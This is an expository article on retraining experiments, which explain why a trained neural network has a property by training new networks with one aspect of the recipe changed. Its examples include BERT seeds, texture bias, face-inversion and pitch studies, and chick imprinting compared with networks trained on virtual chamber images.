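# Retraining experiments: explaining why a trained network has a property by changing how it was trained

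## What does a retraining experiment ask about a network?

A retraining experiment investigates why an artificial neural network has a particular property. Researchers train new networks with one aspect of the training changed and check whether the property still appears. The property may be a behaviour, such as a language model assuming that a nurse is a woman, or an image classifier identifying animals by the texture of their fur rather than their outline. It may also be internal, as when some units respond almost only to faces. Cognitive scientists use retraining to study why perception works as it does, and language model researchers use it to trace a model's skills and biases back to its training text.

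The object under study is the *recipe*, meaning everything that fixes a training run apart from chance.

### From random weights to a trained network

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, its *weight*, and the weights determine what the network does with an input. There are usually too many weights to set by hand. ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition network, has over 23 million adjustable numbers (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022, *The neuroconnectionist research programme*). So training starts from random weights and improves them a little at a time.

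The *objective* defines what counts as improvement. For a language model, it is usually to predict the next word. Trott gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and ..." in *How a model got its weights*. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and its error on this sentence (the *loss*) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If that word is "sugar", the loss is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over a very large amount of text.

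The crudest way to lower the loss is to "twiddle", which means nudging one weight, measuring the loss again, and moving the weight in that direction if the loss fell. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) describes this method as a starting point, but it is far too slow for millions of weights. Backpropagation, the standard procedure, gets the same information for all weights at once. It computes how sensitive the loss is to each weight in the last layer, uses the result to compute the sensitivities one layer back, and so on to the first layer. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with the next batch of examples.

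In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 new copies of BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. Each copy had 12 layers and was trained for two million steps on batches of 256 text sequences, with a learning rate (which scales the size of each step) of 0.0001. Settings like these, which researchers choose before training begins, are called *hyperparameters*. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

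The 25 runs shared all of this and differed in the *seed*, the number that fixes a run's random choices, here the starting weights and the order of the training texts. For each of five runs, the team also saved 28 *checkpoints*, copies of the network partway through training. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, chosen dataset. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned every copy five times on a set of standard language tests and averaged the scores.

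### Four things to change

Doerig and colleagues define a network by its objective, data, architecture and learning rule. A retraining experiment can change any of them.

Suppose a network learns from photographs. To change the objective, researchers could train one version to name the main object in each picture and another, on the same pictures, to match each picture to a caption of the whole scene. To change the data, they could keep the naming task and remove every picture that contains a face. Removing or rewriting part of the data before training is called a *data ablation*.

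The *architecture* is the fixed layout of layers and connections. Many image networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same detectors at every spot in the picture. An experimenter could remove this sharing, so that the network has to learn separate detectors for each spot.

The *learning rule* is the procedure that adjusts the weights. Backpropagation is by far the most common, but a researcher could replace it with a Hebbian rule, which changes a connection according to how far the two units it joins are active together. It can be hard to change only the learning rule. Marblestone and colleagues note that certain Hebbian rules in effect minimise the error in reconstructing the input, so changing the rule can also change the objective. Each rule also has its own hyperparameters, and a learning rate that suits one may not suit another.

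Researchers have to train a network to learn what a changed recipe produces, because no known formula leads from the recipe to the finished network. The recipes themselves are short and readable. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) gives the example of object recognition, where fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns the task. Students come to understand those lines, but anyone's grasp of the finished network's properties is far shallower. Doerig and colleagues compare training to simple cellular automata, which are grid games that have very short rules but whose state after many steps nobody can predict without running them.

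### How the network does it, and why training made it so

How a trained network produces a property is a different question from why training led to a network that works this way.

Researchers study the "how" on the finished network, mostly with two tools. In *probing*, they train a small classifier on the activity of some units to see whether a piece of information, such as a word's grammatical role, is present there. In a *lesion*, they switch off part of the network, without retraining it, and see what gets worse. Trott and a collaborator lesioned small language models to study how they handle ambiguous words. "Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", and the models came to represent the two differently. Certain attention heads, components that let a model draw on earlier words, linked "lamb" to the word that settled its meaning. Switching those heads off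 hurt the models' ability to tell the senses apart more than switching off random heads did. The models kept some of that ability, however, and the larger ones had a good deal of redundancy.

Suppose a network names birds from photographs and gets 90% of the ducks right. Researchers find a dozen units that respond to water. When they switch these units off, accuracy on ducks drops to 55% and accuracy on other birds hardly changes. This explains fairly well how the network recognizes ducks: it uses water as a clue.

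Lesioning a trained network, or removing some of its units, can show which units make it rely on water to recognize ducks, but not why it learned to do so. Perhaps nearly all the duck photographs in the training set showed ponds, so water was an excellent clue. Or perhaps the first layer shrinks each picture so much that a small bird becomes a smudge and only the background is left to go on. The lesion results would be the same in either case, because the finished network is the same. To find out whether the cause is the data or the architecture, researchers have to train new networks, some on ducks pasted onto grass, car parks and snow, and others on the original photographs with a first layer that keeps more detail. If the reliance on water disappears with the new backgrounds, the researchers know that the photographs mattered, but they still don't know which units were responsible.

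It is easy to confuse what a structure does in a trained network with why the network has it. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, warned against this in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). She compared such explanations to the just-so stories people told about animals before Darwin, in which every trait has a purpose. A structure in a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful early in training but is idle by the end. It may also be a side effect that never did anything. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that Saphra takes evolutionary biology as her model for studying networks, while many of her colleagues take neuroscience.

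Saphra's practical advice is to repeat an analysis on several checkpoints, which takes little extra work. Trott's study did so and found that the lesions had no effect early in training, before the models had learned to separate the senses. This result is useful because it links the heads to the skill in time, but it doesn't show what in the training recipe led such heads to form. Saphra acknowledges this limit of observation, writing that "causal claims require interventions". Biologists who study antibiotic resistance, for example, expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for it to happen in nature.

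Most published work on the insides of networks addresses "how" questions. In *Position*, which argues for a science of training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers usually analyse a single model, often at a single checkpoint. After finding a mechanism in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they typically do not know whether it exists in the next larger model or in the same model trained with another seed. In cognitive science, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs focus on the "why" question in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*.

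### The contrast as a difference in rates

Because chance enters every run, one new network under each recipe is not enough. A *retraining contrast* compares two recipes that differ in one chosen respect, and its natural measure is a difference between two rates. Let $p_A$ be the share of networks that have the property when researchers train many of them under recipe A, each with its own seed, and let $p_B$ be the same share under recipe B. The contrast is

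$$\Delta = p_A - p_B .$$

Back to the ducks. Recipe A uses the original photographs, and recipe B uses the same birds on varied backgrounds. The researchers decide beforehand that a network "relies on water" if painting the water out of the test pictures costs it at least 20 points of accuracy on ducks. They train 20 networks under each recipe. Under A, 18 of the 20 rely on water, and under B, 5 do. The estimated contrast is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Its standard error is

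$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{20}} \approx 0.12,$$

so the true difference plausibly lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. The backgrounds matter a lot. They are also not the whole story, since a quarter of the networks picked up the habit without them.

Suppose the researchers had trained only one network per recipe, and that the true rates are 0.90 and 0.25. The two networks would agree 30% of the time, and the researchers would then miss a large effect. If instead the change did nothing, and half of the networks under either recipe relied on water, the two networks would still disagree half the time, and the researchers could see an effect where there was none.

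Earlier work on memorisation defined an effect this way. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) define a score for how far a training procedure memorises an example. The score is the probability that the network gives the example its training label when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) adopts this definition and illustrates it with a picture of a cat labelled "chair". Networks trained on the picture will often answer "chair" and other networks almost never will, so the score is close to 1.

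Feldman and Zhang note that estimating such a difference with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so halving σ takes four times as many. Doing this separately for each of 50,000 examples would take millions of runs. They therefore trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the examples, and used each network as a "with" case for the examples it was trained on and a "without" case for the rest.

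Many properties come in degrees, and a yes-or-no threshold discards that information. Researchers can instead compare averages over seeds, which is how Sellam and colleagues define the effect of an intervention. The logic is the same as for shares, because a share is an average of ones and zeros. Sellam and colleagues also distinguish two designs. When the change comes late, such as an extra round of fine-tuning, researchers can apply it to a copy of each network and compare the original with the altered copy. A new architecture doesn't allow this pairing, so the two groups are separate samples.

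A contrast near zero may not be enough to show that two training methods are equivalent. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two methods with two runs each. The scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With two runs each, a test designed to confirm that the methods lie within 0.01 of each other had only about a 3% chance of succeeding. Even if the methods were exactly equal, the test would need twelve runs of each to have an 80% chance. Testing the same networks on more images would not have solved this, because a larger test set does not reduce the differences between seeds.

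A retraining experiment compares recipes, and a particular network can differ from what its recipe usually produces. Sellam and colleagues separate the *artifact*, the one set of weights that everybody downloads, from the *procedure* that made it. The original BERT beat all 25 of their copies on one of the standard tests, perhaps partly because their set-up was slightly different. Biderman and colleagues find that work tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples also confuses the artifact with the procedure. Some methods in effect reshuffle the data and retrain, while others hold the actual run fixed and examine how each example affected that one model. The two can give different answers because examples that come late in training have more influence.

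### Why existing models are weaker evidence

Comparing existing networks takes much less compute than training new ones, but it makes the cause of a property harder to isolate. Suppose someone collects forty public image networks and finds that those with larger training sets rely less on water. The data may not be the cause, because the networks with more data probably also have more layers, newer architectures and longer training, and some of them learned from captions instead of labels. Statistical adjustment helps only where these differences vary separately, so it can't distinguish the effect of dataset size from that of network size if every network with a large dataset is also a large network. If a dozen of the models were fine-tuned from the same parent, there are also fewer than forty independent cases. Each recipe usually appears with a single seed, so a difference between two networks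 may come from the seed and not the recipe.

Matched runs avoid most of this. If two groups of networks are trained the same way except for the backgrounds of the duck photographs, and each group has enough seeds, a difference between the groups comes from the backgrounds or from something that changed along with them. There are few possible causes, and the experimenter can check them.

Neuroscience offers an example of the weaker kind of evidence. Around 2014, researchers found that the networks with the best scores on engineering benchmarks were also the best at predicting brain activity. Many then tested engineers' models against neural recordings without a well-formed hypothesis, a practice Doerig and colleagues call "computational opportunism". With more recent architectures, better task performance stopped bringing better predictions of neural firing. Researchers could not have foreseen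 this from the early correlation, because the models differed in too many ways at once to show which differences mattered.

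## Can training networks on different tasks show why perception works as it does?

Neuroscientists who compared ready-made models with brains found a correlation but could not tell what caused it. Kanwisher and colleagues argue for training networks specifically to find out. If networks optimised for one task show a phenomenon also seen in people, and networks optimised for other tasks do not, the phenomenon in people may result from optimisation for that task. For example, people may have trouble recognising upside-down faces because evolution and childhood experience tuned their vision to tell upright faces apart.

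Let $p_Y$ be the share of networks trained on task Y that show property X, and $p_Z$ the share for a rival task Z. For the argument to hold, $p_Y$ must be high and $p_Z$ must be low for every rival task. Researchers can train networks on only some of the rival tasks, which is one reason the conclusion is tentative.

Retraining is useful here because anyone with enough computing power can train a network again under different conditions, but nobody can rerun evolution with different demands or raise a child in a world without echoes. Training stands in for evolution and childhood together, without copying the steps of either. So even a perfect match between a network and people wouldn't show whether people inherit a perceptual trait or learn it.

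Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn used this strategy in 1989 to ask why the primate brain has separate pathways for what an object is and where it is. They trained small networks to report which of nine shapes appeared on a 5-by-5 grid, and in which of nine positions. The networks had 18 units between input and output. They learned better when the experimenters divided those units into two separate groups, one for each task, and best with 14 units for shape and 4 for position, the easier task. On this account, separate pathways keep the two tasks from interfering with each other.

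Bullinaria returned to such simulations in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* (2007) and found that the benefit of dividing the units depends on details of the learning algorithm. In many cases undivided networks did better. The 1989 result therefore depended on how the networks were trained, including details that nobody had considered part of the hypothesis.

### Seeing faces and telling them apart

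Turning a picture upside down makes most things somewhat harder to recognise, but faces much harder. Psychologists call this the face inversion effect, and it is classic evidence that face recognition is special. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, asked what kind of training produces this effect and other features of human face perception, such as lower accuracy on faces from unfamiliar races.

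| What the network learned to do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tell individual faces apart | Human-like signatures, including the inversion effect |
| Name kinds of objects | No such signatures |
| Name kinds of objects and detect faces | No such signatures, despite a matched amount of face experience |
| Tell upside-down faces apart | Reversed effect: worse on upright faces |
| Tell cars apart | An inversion effect for cars |

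The network trained to detect faces is the *control condition*, a run that shares the side effects of the change under test but lacks the supposed cause. A network trained to tell faces apart has seen many more faces than an object-naming network and has also been trained to distinguish them. The number of faces is a *confound*, a second difference that could produce the same effect. The detection network saw as many faces but was trained only to detect whether a face was present, and it did not show the signatures. Exposure to faces alone is therefore not enough to produce them, at least in these networks.

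Studies of people support the same conclusion. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) reviews work in which people saw many faces from another age group without having to identify anyone, and did not get better at recognising those faces. Adults are usually worse at recognising children's faces than adults' faces, but teachers, who have to tell children apart, do not show this disadvantage.

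Guy and colleagues then varied the amount of training data. They trained 1,224 networks of one architecture on upright photographs of White adults, using between 2 and 1,000 people and between 1 and 300 pictures of each. They tested whether each network could tell if two new pictures showed the same person. The score is the probability that the network rates a same-person pair as more alike than a different-person pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The gap in score between upright and upside-down faces was 0.006 for networks trained on tens of pictures, 0.018 for hundreds, 0.089 for thousands and 0.18 for tens of thousands. The gap between White and Asian faces also grew, from 0.016 to 0.175.

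Part of this growth is arithmetic, because a network that can barely tell upright faces apart has little accuracy to lose when the faces are turned upside down. But scores on upside-down faces levelled off at a low value while scores on upright ones kept rising, which is also how children improve. Very little of what the networks learned from more upright faces carried over to upside-down ones.

Guy and colleagues call the result a proof of principle, not a model of how people learn. Their networks learned from still pictures labeled with names, while infants repeatedly see a few people who move and speak. Each training set with 200 or more people also had only one run, so it is unclear how much those results would vary by chance.

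### Separate units for faces

Brain imaging shows areas of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to anything else. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs et al., 2022) tested whether this separation could come from optimisation for recognising both faces and other things. Networks trained only on objects did poorly on faces, and networks trained only on faces did poorly on objects. The researchers then trained a network on both tasks without reserving any part of its architecture for either.

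The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes the network, which had more than 100 million adjustable numbers and learned to name about 450 kinds of object and 1,700 celebrities. The team then switched off parts of it in turn. Switching off some units in the deeper layers hurt performance on faces but not objects, and switching off others did the reverse. Switching off units in an early layer, which handles basic geometry, hurt both equally, so early processing was shared between the two tasks and later processing was divided.

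Dobs and her colleagues also trained networks to categorise food, expecting no separation because nobody had evidence of a food area in the visual cortex. The networks separated food anyway, and other teams have since found areas in the human brain that specialise in food. This is the most persuasive part of the work because the finding in brains came second. When a network reproduces a known finding, the match might be due to choices the researchers made with the answer in mind, and that worry is much weaker here.

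The lesions show that separation can arise without a built-in face module, but not that it arises that way in humans. The 2022 study only conjectures that brains specialise for the same reason. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) also warns that switching off one part at a time can mislead, even when two lesions have opposite effects. In that study's small networks, specialisation emerged mostly when resources were tight and the environment contained features worth separating. A face area may thus depend on a brain's resources as well as on what it has to do.

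### Pitch, echoes and altered worlds

In the hearing experiments, Josh McDermott's group at MIT changed the environment in which a network learned but kept its task the same.

A voice or a violin note contains a fundamental frequency and a series of harmonics at multiples of it. People judge pitch much more precisely when the low harmonics are present than when only those above roughly the tenth remain. The usual explanation was that the ear's filters separate low harmonics from one another but blur the high ones together. Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics in pitch perception*, fed the output of a simulated ear to networks and trained them to report the fundamental of short clips of speech and music in noise. They tried 400 architectures and kept the ten best. Across all 400, the networks that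 did better at the task also behaved more like people in pitch experiments.

They then retrained the best architectures with altered simulated ears. Making the ears' filters sharper or broader changed little, but human-like behaviour disappeared when the simulated nerve fibres kept time with the sound wave less precisely. Networks trained on speech and music clips with the low frequencies filtered out became better with high harmonics than with low ones, the opposite of people. So people's advantage with low harmonics probably comes less from the ear's filters than from the sounds they usually hear.

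In *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted to real-world environments*, Francl and McDermott (2022) also used retraining to study how people locate sounds. They gave networks two simulated human ears, trained them in virtual rooms with echoes and background noise, and chose the ten best of 1,500 architectures. The trained networks reproduced many features of human sound localization, including the precedence effect, in which people hear two clicks from different places, a few thousandths of a second apart, as a single click at the place of the first. When the researchers trained the same architectures in virtual spaces without echoes, the precedence effect disappeared. Training without noise, or on unnatural sounds, made other features of the networks' hearing less like people's.

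This contrast is stronger than the one between faces and objects because only one feature of the environment changes, while the objective, the architecture and the simulated ears stay fixed. Nobody could do the corresponding experiment with people.

### The why of the why

Even if X does result from optimisation for Y, one can still ask what about Y leads to X, which is the "why of the why".

The precedence effect, the tendency to locate a sound by its first arrival, has a good explanation. In a room, sound travels straight from its source to the ear, then arrives again slightly later after bouncing off the walls. These echoes come from misleading directions, so a listener locates sources better by trusting the first arrival. This habit would not help in a world without echoes.

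The difficulty of recognizing upside-down faces is harder to explain. The results with cars and upside-down faces rule out an explanation peculiar to faces and suggest that the cause is practice at telling similar things apart when they nearly always appear the same way up. Guy and colleagues cite a parallel in people, since experts at telling budgerigars apart lose much of their skill when the birds are upside down. But these results only identify the training that produces the effect, not which features of a face a network comes to use or why those features are so much less useful upside down.

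One approach is to split a task into parts and train networks on each combination of them. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, did this for pareidolia, which is seeing faces in things like plug sockets. They combined four tasks: identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects. The networks trained to categorise objects matched human brain recordings better than the others did, but they matched about equally well, so they couldn't be distinguished by the recordings alone. Only the network trained both to identify faces and to categorise objects relied on eye-like features, as people do, to classify pictures of face-like objects as faces.

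Researchers can also change the training data. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, compared audio networks with brain scans of 28 people listening to 165 short sounds. Networks trained to recognise speech in background noise predicted the scans better than networks trained on speech in quiet. This may be because human hearing also had to develop in noise, but that explanation is a guess.

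### Where the inference can fail

Several objectives can produce the same property. In *contrastive learning*, a network gets no labels and learns to respond similarly to two altered versions of one picture and differently to different pictures. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) reports face-selective units in such a network. When the researchers silenced these units, recognition generally suffered most for the objects that had activated them most strongly (a correlation of −0.61). Silencing face-selective units only in the early layers also sharply reduced the response to faces in later layers, so the units are connected across layers. Dedicated face units therefore don't prove that a system was optimised to identify people, because a general objective also produces them. The inversion effect is better evidence for that,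 since the object-trained networks lacked it.

Tasks that seem distinct can also overlap. In *Challenging the Classical View*, networks trained to recognise facial expressions with near-human accuracy came to represent identity without being trained on it, and networks trained on identity came to represent expressions. If a researcher had trained only one of the two kinds of network, the property would have seemed to come from that task alone.

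The opposite problem is that one objective can have several solutions. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and networks on pictures with conflicting clues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People went by shape about 96% of the time, and a standard ResNet-50 about 22%. Geirhos and colleagues then retrained the same architecture on the same naming task, with the pictures repainted in random artistic styles, and the figure rose to 81%. Training for object recognition can therefore produce a preference for either texture or shape. Someone who had trained only the standard version might have wrongly concluded that it cannot produce a shape bias.

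Some properties appear without training. Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found face-selective units in networks with random weights. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) separated the effects of architecture and training on a network's similarity to human brain recordings. The architecture alone produced some similarity, but the order of the network's layers matched the order of the brain's visual areas only after training on a real-world categorisation task.

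Kanwisher and colleagues acknowledge the issue and cite *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, which checked a list of perceptual effects in both random and trained networks. One of them is the Thatcher effect. If someone turns the eyes and mouth of a portrait upside down, the result looks grotesque, but turning the whole picture over makes it look almost normal. The researchers measured the distance $d$ between a network's responses to the normal and the altered face, with both upright and then with both inverted, and computed

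$$T = \frac{d_{\text{upright}} - d_{\text{inverted}}}{d_{\text{upright}} + d_{\text{inverted}}}.$$

Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel gives $T = 0$, because turning both upside down doesn't change how much they differ. $T$ was positive for people and for networks trained on object recognition. The network result seems to conflict with the claim that object training leaves out the signatures of face perception, but ordinary object photographs include many people, which may be enough to produce this effect. Other effects appeared in networks with random weights. One was the global advantage, people's tendency to perceive an overall shape before its parts, which the trained networks did not show.

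The comparison also needs $p_0$, the share of *untrained* networks that show X. If $p_0$ is high, training on Y did not create X, although it may have preserved X where other training would have destroyed it.

### Do hard tasks leave room for many solutions?

Cao and Yamins offer a reply to the worry about multiple solutions in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2021). Their *contravariance principle* holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. Take all the networks of some broad type, and let $S(Y)$ be the ones that perform task Y well. If the task also includes a second demand $Y'$, the networks that meet both are

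$$S(Y) \cap S(Y') \subseteq S(Y),$$

and each extra demand can only shrink the set or leave it alone. A brain and a network that both do something very difficult must both belong to a small set, so they are more likely to resemble each other. Toy tasks give no such assurance. The practical advice is to train on tasks as rich and difficult as the ones that animals face.

Studies of hearing give some support to the idea that more demanding training makes networks more like human listeners. Tuckute and colleagues trained two architectures on each of four tasks and on three tasks together, and the networks trained on three tasks together predicted brain responses best. They left out networks trained on tasks with few categories, such as recognising spoken digits, because such tasks are unlikely to constrain a network much. Saddler and colleagues found that networks that did better on the pitch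 task also behaved more like people.

But the mathematics only shows that the set of solutions shrinks, and even a small set can hold two very different solutions. The argument also depends on brains and networks having the same set of possible solutions, although a brain has to run on little energy, with slow and noisy cells, and a network does not. A task with only one workable solution for a brain may therefore have many for a large network. By the principle's reasoning, improving performance should also keep producing better models of the brain, yet some of the state-of-the-art audio models that Tuckute and colleagues tested predicted brain responses substantially worse than others. The principle is a reasonable guess about where to look, but each match still needs its own evidence.

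### The objection from controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, challenge the evidence that networks resemble human vision. Most of that evidence comes from networks predicting brain activity or behaviour well on large sets of photographs. Shape, texture and background are correlated in photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Psychologists separate such factors by varying one at a time, and Bowers and colleagues argue that networks account poorly for many of the resulting findings. If they are right, the optimisation argument loses its first premise, because a network's X may not be the same as the human X.

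Golan and colleagues (2023) replied that deep networks are "a language for expressing computational hypotheses", not a single hypothesis, so when a network fails to show a human effect, that counts against its recipe, and researchers can try another. DiCarlo and colleagues, in a separate commentary, asked critics for models that take in actual images and do better on shared tests. Both replies have some force, but being able to express any hypothesis doesn't confirm one, and the lack of a better model doesn't make the current ones right. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, traces much of this dispute to disagreement about what counts as progress in neuroscience, which more data will not settle.

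The face and hearing studies address part of the criticism, because they test networks on the classic controlled experiments and deliberately change how the networks are trained. A related dispute, over whether learning to navigate explains the brain's grid cells, depends on how many unstated choices go into the training.

Nicholson and Prinz (2022), in *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?*, show how easily a plausible explanation can persist until someone runs the right control. People get slower or less accurate at finding a target in a laboratory display as the number of items grows. These displays are very simple, typically a few coloured bars, and unlike the scenes that shaped human vision. Perhaps this mismatch causes the difficulty.

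The first results fit the idea that search is hard when the displays differ starkly from the images a network was trained on. Nicholson and Prinz took four architectures already trained on natural images, faces or X-rays, froze the layers that extract visual features, and retrained only the final layers to search the simple displays. These networks got worse as the number of items grew, as people do, while networks trained on the search task from scratch did not. The researchers then adapted networks trained on natural images to a search task that used other natural images. Removing the stark mismatch should have removed the difficulty, but the difficulty remained.

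## Do newborn animals and networks learn the same things from the same experience?

The face and hearing studies compared people with networks whose experience was very different from theirs. When a person and such a network behave differently, the cause may be how they learn or what they saw and heard. To separate these causes, researchers need a learner whose whole experience they know. Some animals can be studied this way through *controlled rearing*, in which an experimenter raises an animal from birth or hatching and controls what it can sense.

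Chicks suit these experiments better than monkeys, rats or pigeons. They walk on the first day of life and can do without a parent, so an experimenter can hatch them in darkness and move each one, still in the dark, to its own chamber. They also need no training to show what they recognise. A chick *imprints* on something it sees in its first days, usually its mother, and afterwards tries to stay close to it. If the only thing it has seen is a shape on a screen, it tries to stay close to the shape.

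### One object, seen from one side

In 2013 Justin Wood used imprinting to study how newborns recognise objects. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in detail. Wood raised 35 chicks in white chambers with a screen at either end. For the first week, a single virtual object about 8 cm long appeared on one screen at a time, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Each chick saw one of two objects from one of two sides, which made four rearing conditions, and it saw no other object.

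In the second week, each chick took a 20-minute test every hour. One screen showed the familiar object and the other an unfamiliar one, and the chick passed the trial if it spent more time near the familiar object. That object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new to the chick. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the viewpoint at which the chick had previously seen the familiar one. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore the closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the chick had seen, and a chick that only compared images would have gone to the wrong screen.

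The chicks recognised their object from both the familiar view and the new ones. Wood took this as evidence that "invariant object recognition machinery is an inherent feature of the newborn brain". A week of seeing one object from one side seemed far too little experience to learn such a skill from. Nativists argue on these grounds that newborns need built-in knowledge. Empiricists answer that the experience is richer than it seems. A chick that walks about and tilts its head gets thousands of different images of the same object, and perhaps a general learner could acquire the skill from those.

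### Putting a network in the chick's place

Wood's group later tested the empiricist answer with *digital twins*, virtual copies of the chambers that let them record what a chick would see and train networks on it. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built the copies in Unity, a video game engine, with the same proportions, screens and objects as the real chambers. A virtual chick with a camera in its head walked to a random spot while looking at the object, turned its head in all directions for about ten seconds, and walked on. The camera took ten 64-by-64-pixel images a second. The team collected 80,000 images for each of the four rearing conditions and trained each network from random weights on images from one condition only. They then froze each network and tested it on the objects and viewpoints from Wood's experiment.

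The objective was contrastive learning again, but with time in place of the altered copies of a picture: images that follow each other within 300 milliseconds count as the matching ones. For image $t$, the loss is

$$\ell_t = -\log \frac{e^{s(t,\,t+1)/\tau} + e^{s(t,\,t+2)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{s(t,\,k)/\tau}},$$

where $s(t,k)$ is the similarity between the network's responses to images $t$ and $k$, the sum runs over the other images in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.5. Suppose there are ten other images. If the network responds to the two neighbours exactly as it does to image $t$ (similarity 1) and quite differently to the other eight (similarity 0), the loss is about 0.43. If it responds to all ten in the same way, the loss is about 1.61, so it gains nothing by ignoring what it sees. Neighbouring images usually show the object from slightly different positions, and this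 pushes the network towards a response that survives a change of viewpoint.

The main networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Unlike convolutional networks, they have no built-in assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together, so many researchers think they need far more data. Pandey and colleagues trained four sizes, from 5.8 to 59.4 million parameters, with three seeds for each condition. All four did at least as well as the chicks. They also tested versions trained on 1,250 images, on 10,000 images, or not at all. Accuracy rose with the number of images at nearly the same pace in the three larger sizes, so the bigger networks did not need more data.

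A different transformer, which learned by filling in videos with 90% of the picture hidden, also matched the chicks. Convolutional networks with the time-based objective beat the time-based transformers by 7.3% and the video-filling kind by 19.6%. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the convolutional architecture gives an initial advantage, but they say more experiments are needed to find the source of the gap. The difference in batch size in their experiments is another possible cause. The convolutional networks trained on batches of 512 images and the time-based transformers on batches of 128, so the convolutional networks had four times as many other images to distinguish each image from.

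In the 2024 study, Pandey and colleagues trained convolutional networks with five other objectives, none of which used time. After 10,000 images, these networks scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Networks also reached the chicks' level when each block of layers learned from its own error, without backpropagation through the whole network. The team, which includes Wood, withdrew his 2013 conclusion. They now think the inborn part is a general ability to learn from how images follow one another in time, and that the chick's surroundings supply the rest.

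### What the networks' score measures

The chicks and the networks took slightly different tests. A chick answers by walking to a screen, but a frozen network only produces numbers. To turn these numbers into an answer, the researchers added a *linear readout*, a single layer that classifies each image as one of the two objects. They trained this layer on 11,000 labelled images of both objects, from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the twelfth. The chicks had no labels and did not see the second object before the tests began.

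The researchers argue that a readout this simple can only find information the network already contains, which is why neuroscientists use the same technique on recorded neurons. They also trained readouts on one viewpoint range instead of eleven, and the transformers still did about as well as the chicks. That removes part of the advantage, but the readout still learned from labelled pictures of both objects, and it is easier to tell two familiar objects apart than to recognise the only familiar one.

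Some of the skill was also there before training. The 2024 study scored convolutional networks with random weights through the same kind of readout:

| Convolutional network | Untrained | Trained in the virtual chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, time-based objective | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, contrastive objective with altered images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, contrastive objective with altered images | 76.1% | about 80% |

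Experience accounted for most of the small networks' performance and very little of the largest one's. In the 34-layer network, the architecture and the readout together seem to have nearly solved the task. The 4-layer network is better evidence of learning, since it began close to chance.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that the readout matters even more. Pandey and colleagues trained networks on video from cameras that adults wore on their heads during everyday activities, then gave them Wood's test. These networks did about as well as the chamber-trained ones. Some training recipes worked better with the everyday video, two worked better with the chamber, and others showed no difference. The team takes this to mean that a bare room with one object can teach as much as the outside world. The result can also be read less favourably, because a network can pass without ever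 having seen the chick's object, whereas a chick has to know which of the two objects is its own. The score shows that a network's responses distinguish the two objects, but not that the network has learned to recognise one.

The researchers also tried a test closer to the chick's. They froze a transformer and trained a decoder to reconstruct images from its responses, using only images of the imprinted object. They then showed it both objects and counted the one reconstructed with less error as the network's choice. This version needs no labels, and the second object is as new to the network as it is to the chick. In the 2023 study the score was 62.1%, which over 576 trials is clearly better than guessing, but only modestly.

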